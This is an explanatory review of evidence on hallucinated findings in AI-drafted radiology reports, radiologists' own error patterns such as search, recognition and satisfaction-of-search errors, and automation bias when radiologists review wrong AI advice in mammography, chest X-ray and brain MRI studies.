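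GPT-5.1's rate ranged from 29.8% to 96.5% on the same images, depending on the request. A model asked for a differential diagnosis is almost forced to name diseases, even when the lungs are healthy. The yes-or-no rates make some models look better than they are. The right answer was "no" for 21% of the questions, so a program could have kept its error rate to 21% by always answering "yes" without looking at the image. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT mostly answered "yes", and their error rates were 20.8% and 20.9%.

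Of the tasks tested, describing the findings is the most similar to drafting a report, and its rates were higher than the headline figures. But those rates include omissions, and 82% of the images had at least one labelled abnormality that could be omitted. Normal images have no abnormalities to omit, so every flag on a normal image is for a false finding. GPT-5.1's rate on normal images was 54.0%, although this figure again includes answers to requests for a differential diagnosis.

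The labels are another weakness, because they contain only what the radiologists had reported. Wang and Li did not penalise a model for naming a disease that the report had called uncertain. To validate their software, two co-authors trained in clinical informatics, not radiology, annotated 250 answers by hand, and its results closely matched theirs. This is evidence that the software matches words to labels correctly, but it doesn't show whether a disputed shadow was really on the film.

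The severity ratings are even less reliable. They came mainly from an AI judge, which flagged 34 of the 38 answers that the annotators considered free of hallucinations. The judge also found severe errors in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers about normal images, although the word-matching software had found errors of any kind in only 7.6%.

This weakens the claim that normal radiographs have the worst errors. Wang and Li based that claim on severity, with 51.9% of the hallucinations on normal images receiving the top grade, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. But their example of a top-grade error is a pneumothorax invented on a normal image, so the difference is partly a product of the grading scale. Only Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had their highest hallucination rates on normal images. The other four models had lower rates on normal images than on most abnormal ones, partly because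 normal images have no abnormal findings to omit.

Wang and Li also found that models over-reported common conditions and missed rare ones. The conditions they most often invented were lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), while they missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. This pattern would fit a bias toward conditions that are common in the training data, although some of the "invented" opacities could be real ones missing from the labels.

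The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%, Qwen2-VL gave 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained a hallucination. Wang and Li calculated each model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash.

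GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The open models were older, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. None of the five text-writing models was built specifically to draft reports. The rates therefore indicate what could happen if someone gave a radiograph to a general chatbot of that period, but they are a poor guide to newer models or to products trained on millions of reports.

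### Drafts and radiologists' reports under the same readers

In a 2025 study of chest X-rays by Hong and colleagues, the same readers applied the same rules to AI drafts and radiologists' reports, which makes the error rate for drafts easier to interpret. The readers made 8,580 assessments of each type of report. They recorded a false finding in 11.3% of the assessments of drafts and 9.7% of those of radiologists' reports, and a missed finding in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. They accepted 70.5% of the drafts and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. These figures come from a summary of the study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026).

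The model therefore came close to the radiologists on all three measures. But the readers assessed the same reports repeatedly, so there were far fewer than 8,580 independent cases. This makes the 1.6-percentage-point difference in false findings less certain than it looks.

Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed from 2.4 million Mayo studies. The model builds on MAIRA-2 and receives the earlier image and report as well as the new images. Nine radiologists took part, and three of them read each report without knowing its source. They also saw the earlier images, so they could check comparisons as well as findings. The researchers excluded cases with missing or invalid assessments, which left 561 of the 600 cases.

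The readers found a critical error, one that could affect the patient's care, in 4.6% of their assessments of drafts and 3.0% of their assessments of the original reports. When minor errors are included, 20.7% of the drafts and 15.4% of the originals needed a change. Sharma and colleagues contrast the drafts' 4.6% critical error rate with 18% for an earlier model, Flamingo-CXR, although the cases and readers were different.

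Sharma and colleagues sorted errors into missing sentences and errors that a reader could fix by changing or deleting a sentence. The second group includes fabricated findings, which they did not count separately, as well as wrong locations and missing details. Readers noted errors in this group in 12.3% of their assessments of MAIRA-X's drafts and 11.0% of their assessments of the radiologists' original reports. They therefore noticed a fabricated finding in at most 12.3% of their assessments of the drafts, which is consistent with the 11.3% in Hong and colleagues' study. The difference between AI and radiologists was larger for missing sentences (12.7% against 8.0%).

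These rates depend heavily on who reads the reports. More than 80% of the marked errors were marked by only one of the three readers, a disagreement that a study with one reader per report would have missed. The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every case with a possible critical error and decided by majority, which reduced the critical error rate to 3.1% for the drafts and 1.2% for the radiologists' reports. The gap in percentage points stayed about the same, but the drafts' rate was now about two and a half times that of the radiologists' reports, up from one and a half times.

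The way Sharma and colleagues prepared the training reports may have helped MAIRA-X avoid inventing phone calls. To protect patients' privacy, they had another AI model remove specific dates and times, as well as statements about discussing results with another radiologist. They did not test whether removing these details had this effect.

The test conditions also favoured the model, which was trained on Mayo reports and judged by Mayo radiologists on patients from one Mayo site. But half of the cases came from a set in which every patient had a tube or catheter, and both the model and the original radiologists made more errors on those.

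### CT, MRI and ultrasound

Drafts of CT reports contain more unsupported findings. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four collections of chest and abdominal CT scans. Its software uses a language model to split the draft and the radiologist's report into separate findings, match them and identify which differences are clinically significant. An abnormality in the draft with no counterpart in the radiologist's report counts as unsupported. The drafts contained between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported or misstated significant findings per report, depending on the model and the collection.

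Corbière and colleagues compared the models with a standard report describing a normal scan, using the same text for every patient. This fixed text misses nearly every disease but adds almost no false ones. In 38 of 41 combinations of model and scan collection, the models made significantly more clinically important errors than the fixed text. No model beat it on abdominal CT. On one collection of chest scans, a model called NV-Reason-CT did better, with 1.67 clinically important errors per report against 2.11 for the fixed text. Even there, only 53% of the clinically important findings it reported matched the radiologist's report without a major error.

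Some of the unsupported findings had little to do with the image. Drafts from a model called Merlin described the uterus as removed in 84% of the patients in one abdominal imaging collection, and in 86% of those whose radiologist had described a prostate. Drafts from another model, CT-CHAT, mentioned atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the patients whose radiologist had reported it and 49% of those whose radiologist had not. A mention was only about 1.2 times as likely when the radiologist had reported the condition, so it is almost useless as evidence of atelectasis. The figures for NV-Reason-CT were 47% and 11%, a ratio of more than four.

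Like Wang and Li, Corbière and colleagues used the radiologist's report as the reference standard. To allow for gaps in the reports, they calculated what share of the unsupported findings would have to no longer count as errors for the best model to match the fixed text. That share was 43% in one of the chest collections and 69% in one of the abdominal ones. Radiologists also reviewed the software's assessments of 60 reports. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted but downgraded 25 of the 100 it had classified as significant. The rates of significant errors are therefore probably too high, though not by enough to explain the models' poor results.

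There is much less evidence for MRI and ultrasound than for chest X-rays. Of the 101 studies that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, 36 concerned chest X-rays, 10 MRI and six ultrasound. They judged no study at low risk of bias, and the definitions of errors varied too much for the results to be combined. The only counts of false findings in their review come from Hong and colleagues' chest X-ray study, so they give no rate for MRI or ultrasound.

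Huang, Zhu and Ni also found a problem that could make published rates too low. They rated all 68 technical validation studies as having a high or serious risk of bias in how researchers handled failed outputs. If researchers drop unusable drafts, the count may miss the worst errors.

### How many fabricated findings matter

An invented finding, such as a harmless cyst, may not change the patient's treatment. Corbière and colleagues collected some evidence on how often fabricated findings are clinically insignificant. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, to rewrite 100 CT reports in three versions each and insert up to seven clinically significant errors per version. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original report and logged 1,582 errors in total. Of these, 57% were hallucinations, and the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant.

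The share of fabricated findings that are harmless may differ from 71% in real drafts, because a language model inserted these errors on purpose and a drafting model may invent different things. The radiologists also compared one text with another, without seeing the scan, and they often disagreed about what was significant. On a scale where 1 means that two radiologists ranked the reports identically and 0 means no relationship, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

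The share they considered insignificant also fell as the number of inserted errors rose, from 83% in versions with one or two errors to 65% in those with five to seven. A single invented detail may look trivial, but several are more likely to include one that matters. Clinicians still have to spend time checking and deleting the harmless ones.

### Small error rates across many findings

A report comments on many possible findings, so a model can be very accurate on each one and still produce many drafts with an error. Suppose a model checks every chest X-ray for 57 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each. In a patient who has none of them, the chance that the model gets all 57 right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 57 times, if the errors are independent:

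chance of at least one false finding = 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44%

With a specificity of 99.9%, the chance is about 5.5%. Across 1,000 normal films, the first model would write about 436 drafts with at least one false finding and the second about 55.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A skin fold or a badly positioned patient may cause several false findings in one draft, so the same number of errors affects fewer drafts. With a specificity of 99%, normal patients average 0.57 false findings each, however the errors are distributed. The share of their drafts with at least one false finding could range from 1%, if all the errors fell on the same patients, to 57%, if no draft had more than one.

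The same multiplication with Lim and colleagues' 15 published specificities for AIRead gives a 60% chance of at least one false finding, compared with 24% for the radiologists. Both figures are probably too high for a healthy person, because Lim and colleagues measured specificity in emergency patients. Many of these patients had other diseases that can resemble the one being assessed, and only 78 of the 478 had a normal CT.

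It is also hard to show that a model is accurate enough. AIRead reported no false pneumothorax in 469 patients, a specificity of 100%, but with that number of patients, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 99.2%. If the true specificity were 99.2% for each of 57 independent findings, 37% of normal patients would get a draft with at least one false finding.

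## Which errors do radiologists make and miss without AI?

Decades of research show that radiologists often fail to report abnormalities that are visible on the image, sometimes after looking straight at them. They also report false findings, but most of this research is about misses. Physicians use the same habits of looking and judging when they review an AI draft, so these studies give some idea of which errors they are likely to catch.

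### Why published error rates differ

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites average error rates of 3–5% for the examinations radiologists report from day to day and about 30% for those that researchers re-read later. Both figures can be true of the same radiologists, because most ordinary scans have nothing important to miss, while researchers often re-read scans that they know or suspect are abnormal. According to *To err is human; analysis finds radiologists very human* (Brice, 2010), Young Kim, a radiologist at two US Army hospitals, told a conference that the error rate was 3–4% for all examinations and as much as 33% for abnormal ones. For example, if 120 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality and radiologists miss it in 30% of them, they make 36 errors, which is 30% of the abnormal scans but only 3.6% of all scans.

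Rates are lower still when a hospital counts only the errors that someone noticed. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports one count of 1,113 errors in 179,373 chest examinations (0.62%) and 497 in 116,851 abdominal ones (0.43%). Radiology Business' *Study finds low overall discrepancy rate between residents, attending radiologists* puts the rate of disagreement between residents and the senior radiologists who checked their preliminary reports at 1.4%. As with reviews of AI drafts, a low rate of disagreement could mean that the first version had few errors or that the senior radiologists missed the same things.

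Reviewers find more apparent misses in earlier scans when they know the patient's outcome. Brady describes a study of earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for reviewers who knew the later findings. The 75% figure is therefore a poor measure of what the first radiologist should have seen.

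Some discrepancies counted as errors are differences of opinion about an ambiguous image. Three abdominal specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read 60 CT scans, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. In another study Brady cites, specialists in brain and spine imaging found major discrepancies in 13% of the CT and MRI reports that general radiologists had written. A radiologist who deletes an uncertain finding from an AI draft might therefore have kept it on another day.

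### Missed nodules that radiologists had looked at

In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest radiographs for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains how they used the recordings to divide misses into three types:

- In a **search error**, the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. These were about 30% of the misses.
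- In a **recognition error**, the gaze reached the nodule but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had not picked it out from the background. These were about 25%.
- In a **decision error**, the gaze stayed longer, so the radiologist had probably noticed something and judged it to be harmless or normal. These were about 45%.

Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found even fewer search errors. Seven experienced radiologists looked for 81 nodules in 120 chest images and missed 27.2% of them. Eye tracking of four of the radiologists showed that they had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, and at the nodules they reported for about twice as long. When they correctly judged an area clear, they did so within one second 80% of the time, so a long look at an area that goes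 unreported is a warning sign of a missed nodule. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, a review, describes research in which radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they read an image a second time with feedback based on where their gaze had lingered.

The percentages for recognition and decision errors are less certain than they look. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit may put misses in the wrong group. The finding that radiologists looked at many of the nodules they missed doesn't depend on that limit.

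Search is harder on CT because the radiologist has to scroll through a stack of images. In an experiment with 157 nodules, radiologists searched an average of only 26.7% of the lung tissue. Individual radiologists looked near 86 to 143 of the nodules and found 47 to 114. Search errors made up about 60% of misses among "scanners", who look across each slice before moving on, and 30% among "drillers", who watch one part of the lung while scrolling through it. The proportions also depend on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports almost no search errors in a study of virtual flights through the colon, where most misses were recognition errors.

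### Kim and Mansfield's classification

Kim and Liem Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, sorted errors by cause instead of by gaze. They studied 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010 in which a diagnosis had been delayed. Two radiologists reviewed each case and could assign it several causes, which gave 1,269 errors in total. The table combines the shares of errors in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* with the shares of cases in *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024). It leaves out complications of procedures and poor communication, which were very rare.

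| Type | What went wrong | Share of errors | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreading | Missed a visible finding | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfaction of search | Missed a further finding after the first | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | Saw the finding but gave the wrong cause | 9% | 17% |
| Location | Missed a finding outside the main area of interest | 7% | 14% |
| Satisfaction of report | Relied too much on an earlier report | 6% | 12% |
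| Prior examination | Did not consult earlier scans or reports | 5% | 11% |
| Lack of knowledge | Did not know what the finding meant | 3% | 6% |
| Technique | Missed a finding because of the limits of the examination | 2% | 4% |
| History | Had an incorrect or incomplete patient history | 2% | 3% |
| Complacency | Read too much into a finding | 1% | 2% |

Researchers often simplify such lists into perceptual errors, in which the radiologist does not identify the abnormality, and cognitive errors, in which the radiologist identifies it but misjudges its meaning. Brady classes 60–80% of errors as perceptual and 20–40% as cognitive. These shares are hard to compare with Kundel and Nodine's, because a report that doesn't mention a nodule doesn't show whether the radiologist overlooked it or saw it and dismissed it. Radiologists probably saw and dismissed some of the abnormalities that Kim and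 Mansfield counted as "underreading."

Only the last row of the table is mainly about false positives, and it accounts for about 13 of the 656 cases. False findings may be more common than this suggests, because Kim defined an error as a missed diagnosis that someone later corrected, and took the cases from difficult-case conferences and his own files. A false finding in a healthy patient therefore had little chance of being included. Hong and colleagues' readers looked for both kinds of error, and marked false findings in radiologists' reports a little more than half as often as missed ones.

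The balance between missed and false findings also depends on the task. In the CT study described in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, readers missed almost two nodules per lung on average but marked a false nodule in fewer than one lung in ten.

### Earlier findings, earlier reports and first impressions

Satisfaction of search means that finding one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to report another. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that later experiments contradicted the explanation behind the name, which is that readers are satisfied with the first finding and stop looking. In Samuel and colleagues' eye-tracking study of chest radiographs, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors were 20% more common when there were several abnormalities than when there was one. The first finding seems to affect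 how well readers recognise the next one, even when they keep searching.

Satisfaction of report is the repetition of a mistake from an earlier report. Kim and Mansfield blamed reliance on an earlier report in 12% of their cases. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on later examinations in 196 of the 656 cases (30%). These figures come from case reviews, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. Some of the repeated misses would have happened even without the earlier report, because an abnormality that is hard to see on one scan may be hard to see on the next. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same scans to radiologists with a correct earlier report, a wrong one or none.

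Anchoring is a more general tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. In a classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers and asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant.

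First impressions in radiology are usually relevant, so it is harder to tell when a radiologist gives them too much weight. In a study Brady cites, five experienced radiologists read the same radiographs twice, five months apart, and averaged 77% accuracy without clinical information and 80% with it. Correct information helped slightly, but the study did not test misleading information. Sorantin and colleagues recommend that radiologists form their own interpretation before reading anyone else's.

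### Inattentional blindness in scans and reports

People concentrating on one task can fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews the best-known radiology experiment, in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

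A gorilla has no medical meaning, so a later experiment used real abnormalities. Of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that both abnormalities were in the same scan, so noticing one could have led a radiologist to look for others. The task was also narrower than ordinary reporting, in which the radiologist is responsible for the whole scan.

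Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested how physicians read radiology reports rather than images. They gave 90 non-radiologist physicians four reports and 12 minutes to list the abnormalities and suggest next steps. One report contained an out-of-place line between two sentences about bones. For 46 physicians, the line described a normal eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." For the other 44, it was a quotation from the TV series *Doctor Who*. Three-quarters of the physicians noticed the quotation, but only 21.7% noticed the eye examination.

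The sentence about the eye examination resembles an unsourced statement in an AI draft because it is routine medical language that could not have come from the scan. The low detection rate may not apply to radiologists checking a draft, because Kates and colleagues' physicians had no images and no instructions to look for mistakes. Some may also have noticed the sentence without mentioning it.

### Do readers miss more when disease is rare?

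In the laboratory, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time, 16% when they were present 10% of the time and 30% when they were present 1% of the time.

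In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe looked for the same effect in a breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the women had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing that they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

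Other radiology research has found that disease prevalence has little or no effect on accuracy. In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate patients with a disease from those without it. In experiments on lung nodules, readers who expected more disease took about 2.3 seconds longer to decide but were not clearly more accurate.

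These results conflict less than they seem to. Readers may require more evidence before reporting a disease when it is rare. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, but the area under the curve would stay the same because it does not depend on how much evidence they require. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data, readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, which is consistent with this explanation. In Evans and colleagues' study, false positives were also less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although this difference could be due to chance.

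A change in the threshold probably does not fully explain Evans and colleagues' result. The standard model of such decisions assumes that the evidence for cancer follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy patients and one for those with cancer. In that model, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false positives from 20% to about 42%. They rose only to 27%, so the readers also seem to have distinguished cancer from normal tissue better in the laboratory. The setting may have helped, or the small number of cases may have exaggerated the difference.

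### Predictions for reviewing a draft

None of these readers was checking an AI draft, so the following are predictions. Trials of draft reports and experiments with wrong AI advice test them more directly.

**Reviewers should catch false findings more easily than omissions.** When a draft reports a "small left apical pneumothorax," the reviewer knows where to look, which should prevent most search errors. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to search the whole image as if there were no draft. The difference should be larger on CT and MRI, where there is more to search. But knowing where to look does not prevent decision errors. In a study by Manning and colleagues, radiologists looked for a long time at most of the spots they reported, including the ones they wrongly called nodules.

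**A vague opacity should be harder to refute than a large pneumothorax.** If normal lung markings reach the chest wall all the way round, the reviewer can confidently delete a reported large pneumothorax. A "subtle opacity" has no such clear test, because overlapping vessels or a shallow breath can make normal lung look whiter. Anchoring would then make the reviewer more likely to leave the sentence in. However, Manning and colleagues found that a nodule's conspicuousness, scored from its size, contrast and edges, explained only about 0.5% of the variation in how readily radiologists reported it. All the nodules were 5 to 20 mm across, so this result may not apply to a comparison between a faint haze and a collapsed lung.

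**Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve.** If the laboratory figures applied, reviewers would miss 16% of errors when one draft in ten had an error, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Among 1,000 drafts, they would miss 16 errors at the higher error rate and three at the lower one. Patients would still be better off with the more accurate model, even though its reviewers would be less vigilant.

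Correcting one error in an AI-drafted report may make a reviewer less likely to notice the next, just as finding one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist more likely to miss another (satisfaction of search). For example, a reviewer who has just deleted a false pneumothorax might overlook that the consolidation is on the wrong side. The evidence for this prediction is weaker because the experiments tested images with several abnormalities, not text with several mistakes.

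**Reviewers will probably often miss invented comparisons with earlier scans.** A reviewer has to open the patient's record to refute one, and Kim and Mansfield found that radiologists had failed to consult earlier scans or reports in 11% of their cases. Phrases like "unchanged since March" are also common in radiology reports, so they give the reviewer little reason to check. The type of scan makes no difference, because the evidence for CT, MRI and ultrasound is also in the record.

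## What happens to radiologists' judgement when AI advice is wrong?

Radiologists sometimes follow wrong AI advice, even on images they would have read correctly alone. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a radiologist acts on a false alarm, such as a mark on a normal blood vessel. In an error of omission, a radiologist misses an abnormality because the software did not mark it. When AI drafts the report, an error of commission means leaving a false finding in, and an error of omission means failing to add an abnormality missing from the draft.

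The tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI output. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

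### False alarms on mammograms and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

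| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy above what they could have managed alone. The experiment included no unaided readings, so the size of this benefit is unknown. If, for example, these readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly without help, correct advice added about 20 points and wrong advice took away about 40. Each reader also saw the correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, which may have differed in difficulty. A BI-RADS category is a judgement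 on a scale, so advice probably sways it more easily than a decision about whether a lung has collapsed.

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow AI suggestions of a category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups. An inflated category resembles a false finding in a draft report because both make the image seem more worrying than it is.

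In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists with false alarms that commercial software had produced on its own. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel, such as a loop, as an aneurysm.

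The three least experienced readers, residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, called the falsely marked vessels "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the marks and in seven with them. They recommended a follow-up MRI nine times without the marks and 21 times with them. Three board-certified radiologists went from 18 "certainly not" ratings to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Three neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

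Recognising a false alarm may not prevent its consequences. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A reviewer might keep a doubtful finding in a draft for the same reason.

The study was small, and the readers had to look at the marks before the plain images, which probably strengthened the effect. The marked vessels also looked somewhat like aneurysms. A drafting model can report a finding when nothing on the image resembles it, and a finding like that should be easier to reject.

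### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested errors of omission with 10 readers from England's breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and falsely marked 14 normal ones.

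For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The typical reader went from finding 10 of them to finding five or six.

On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, the readers raised fewer false alarms with the software than without it, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which six of the 10 readers had wrongly marked something when they worked alone. Only two did so with the software, although it displayed three false marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have been low enough to reassure the readers.

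The order of the readings could also explain the results, because everyone read alone first and with the software second. If the readers had simply become less willing to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found.

A larger Swedish study has the same weakness and a similar result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms in pairs, first without AI and then with software from the same company. Half of the women had cancer. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it.

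These changes brought the radiologists closer to the software, which had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% on its own. Across the two readings of each mammogram, the radiologists changed from "suspicious" to "normal" 168 times and from "normal" to "suspicious" only six times. Of the changes to "normal", 111 were correct and 57 dismissed a cancer. The radiologists were more likely to drop a subtle sign, such as slightly distorted tissue, than a clear one, such as calcium deposits.

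In both mammography studies, experienced readers were more easily misled when the software failed to mark an abnormality than when it made a false mark. If the same is true of drafts, an experienced reviewer will delete many false findings but add few of the missing ones.

### What eye tracking shows about AI marks

Taib and colleagues also recorded where their readers looked. On the cancers the software had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On the normal mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These differences seem too small to explain why the readers missed cancers, although Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data did explain it. Over a 25-second reading, the drop in the fixation rate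 amounts to less than one fixation. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them, as radiologists do with many of the lung nodules they miss.

Correct marks have larger effects on gaze, but these effects differ between studies. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%). The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so the narrower search did not make them less accurate overall. It could still be a disadvantage when the software has not marked the cancer.

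In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists viewed 180 chest radiographs with and without boxes around possible nodules. When a box was correct, the radiologists reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Boxes therefore don't always make radiologists search less, at least when the radiologists know their eyes are being tracked.

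### Large differences between readers

The three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study reacted very differently to wrong boxes. The table shows how many films each radiologist read correctly, out of 12 normal films with a false box and 12 films with a nodule but no box. The times are medians for films with a correct box.

| Radiologist | False box: without and with boxes shown | Missing box: without and with boxes shown | Reading time with boxes |
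|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 11 | 7 and 8 | 14.6 seconds |
| 2 | 7 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 5.2 seconds |
| 3 | 12 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 13.2 seconds |

Radiologist 2 often made both kinds of error by following the boxes, while the other two mostly did not. All three knew the boxes were supposed to have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Radiologist 2 was also by far the fastest, which is consistent with the idea that people who check less rely on the software more, though three readers are too few to establish this. Averaging the three readers' results would have suggested a moderate bias that none of them had.

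Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how the effect of AI assistance varied among 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest radiographs. Error was the difference between each estimate and the reference standard on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI assistance on these averages ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. After the researchers corrected for chance variation, average error fell by 0.47 points among the half who benefited most and rose by 0.36 points among the other half.

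Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Less accurate radiologists seem to gain the most if researchers measure skill and benefit on the same cases, because someone who reads a case badly by chance will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI. The link between low accuracy and benefit largely disappeared when the researchers used separate cases. Radiologists benefited less, or got worse, when the AI's estimates were further from the truth.

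### Evidence of resistance, and gains from correct advice

Some experiments found little harm from wrong advice. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians were much less accurate on chest X-rays that the AI had got wrong, but they were about as inaccurate on those images when they saw no AI prediction, so the images were probably harder. If the analysis had only compared right advice with wrong advice, this would have looked like automation bias, which is another reason to be cautious about the size of Dratsch and colleagues' effect.

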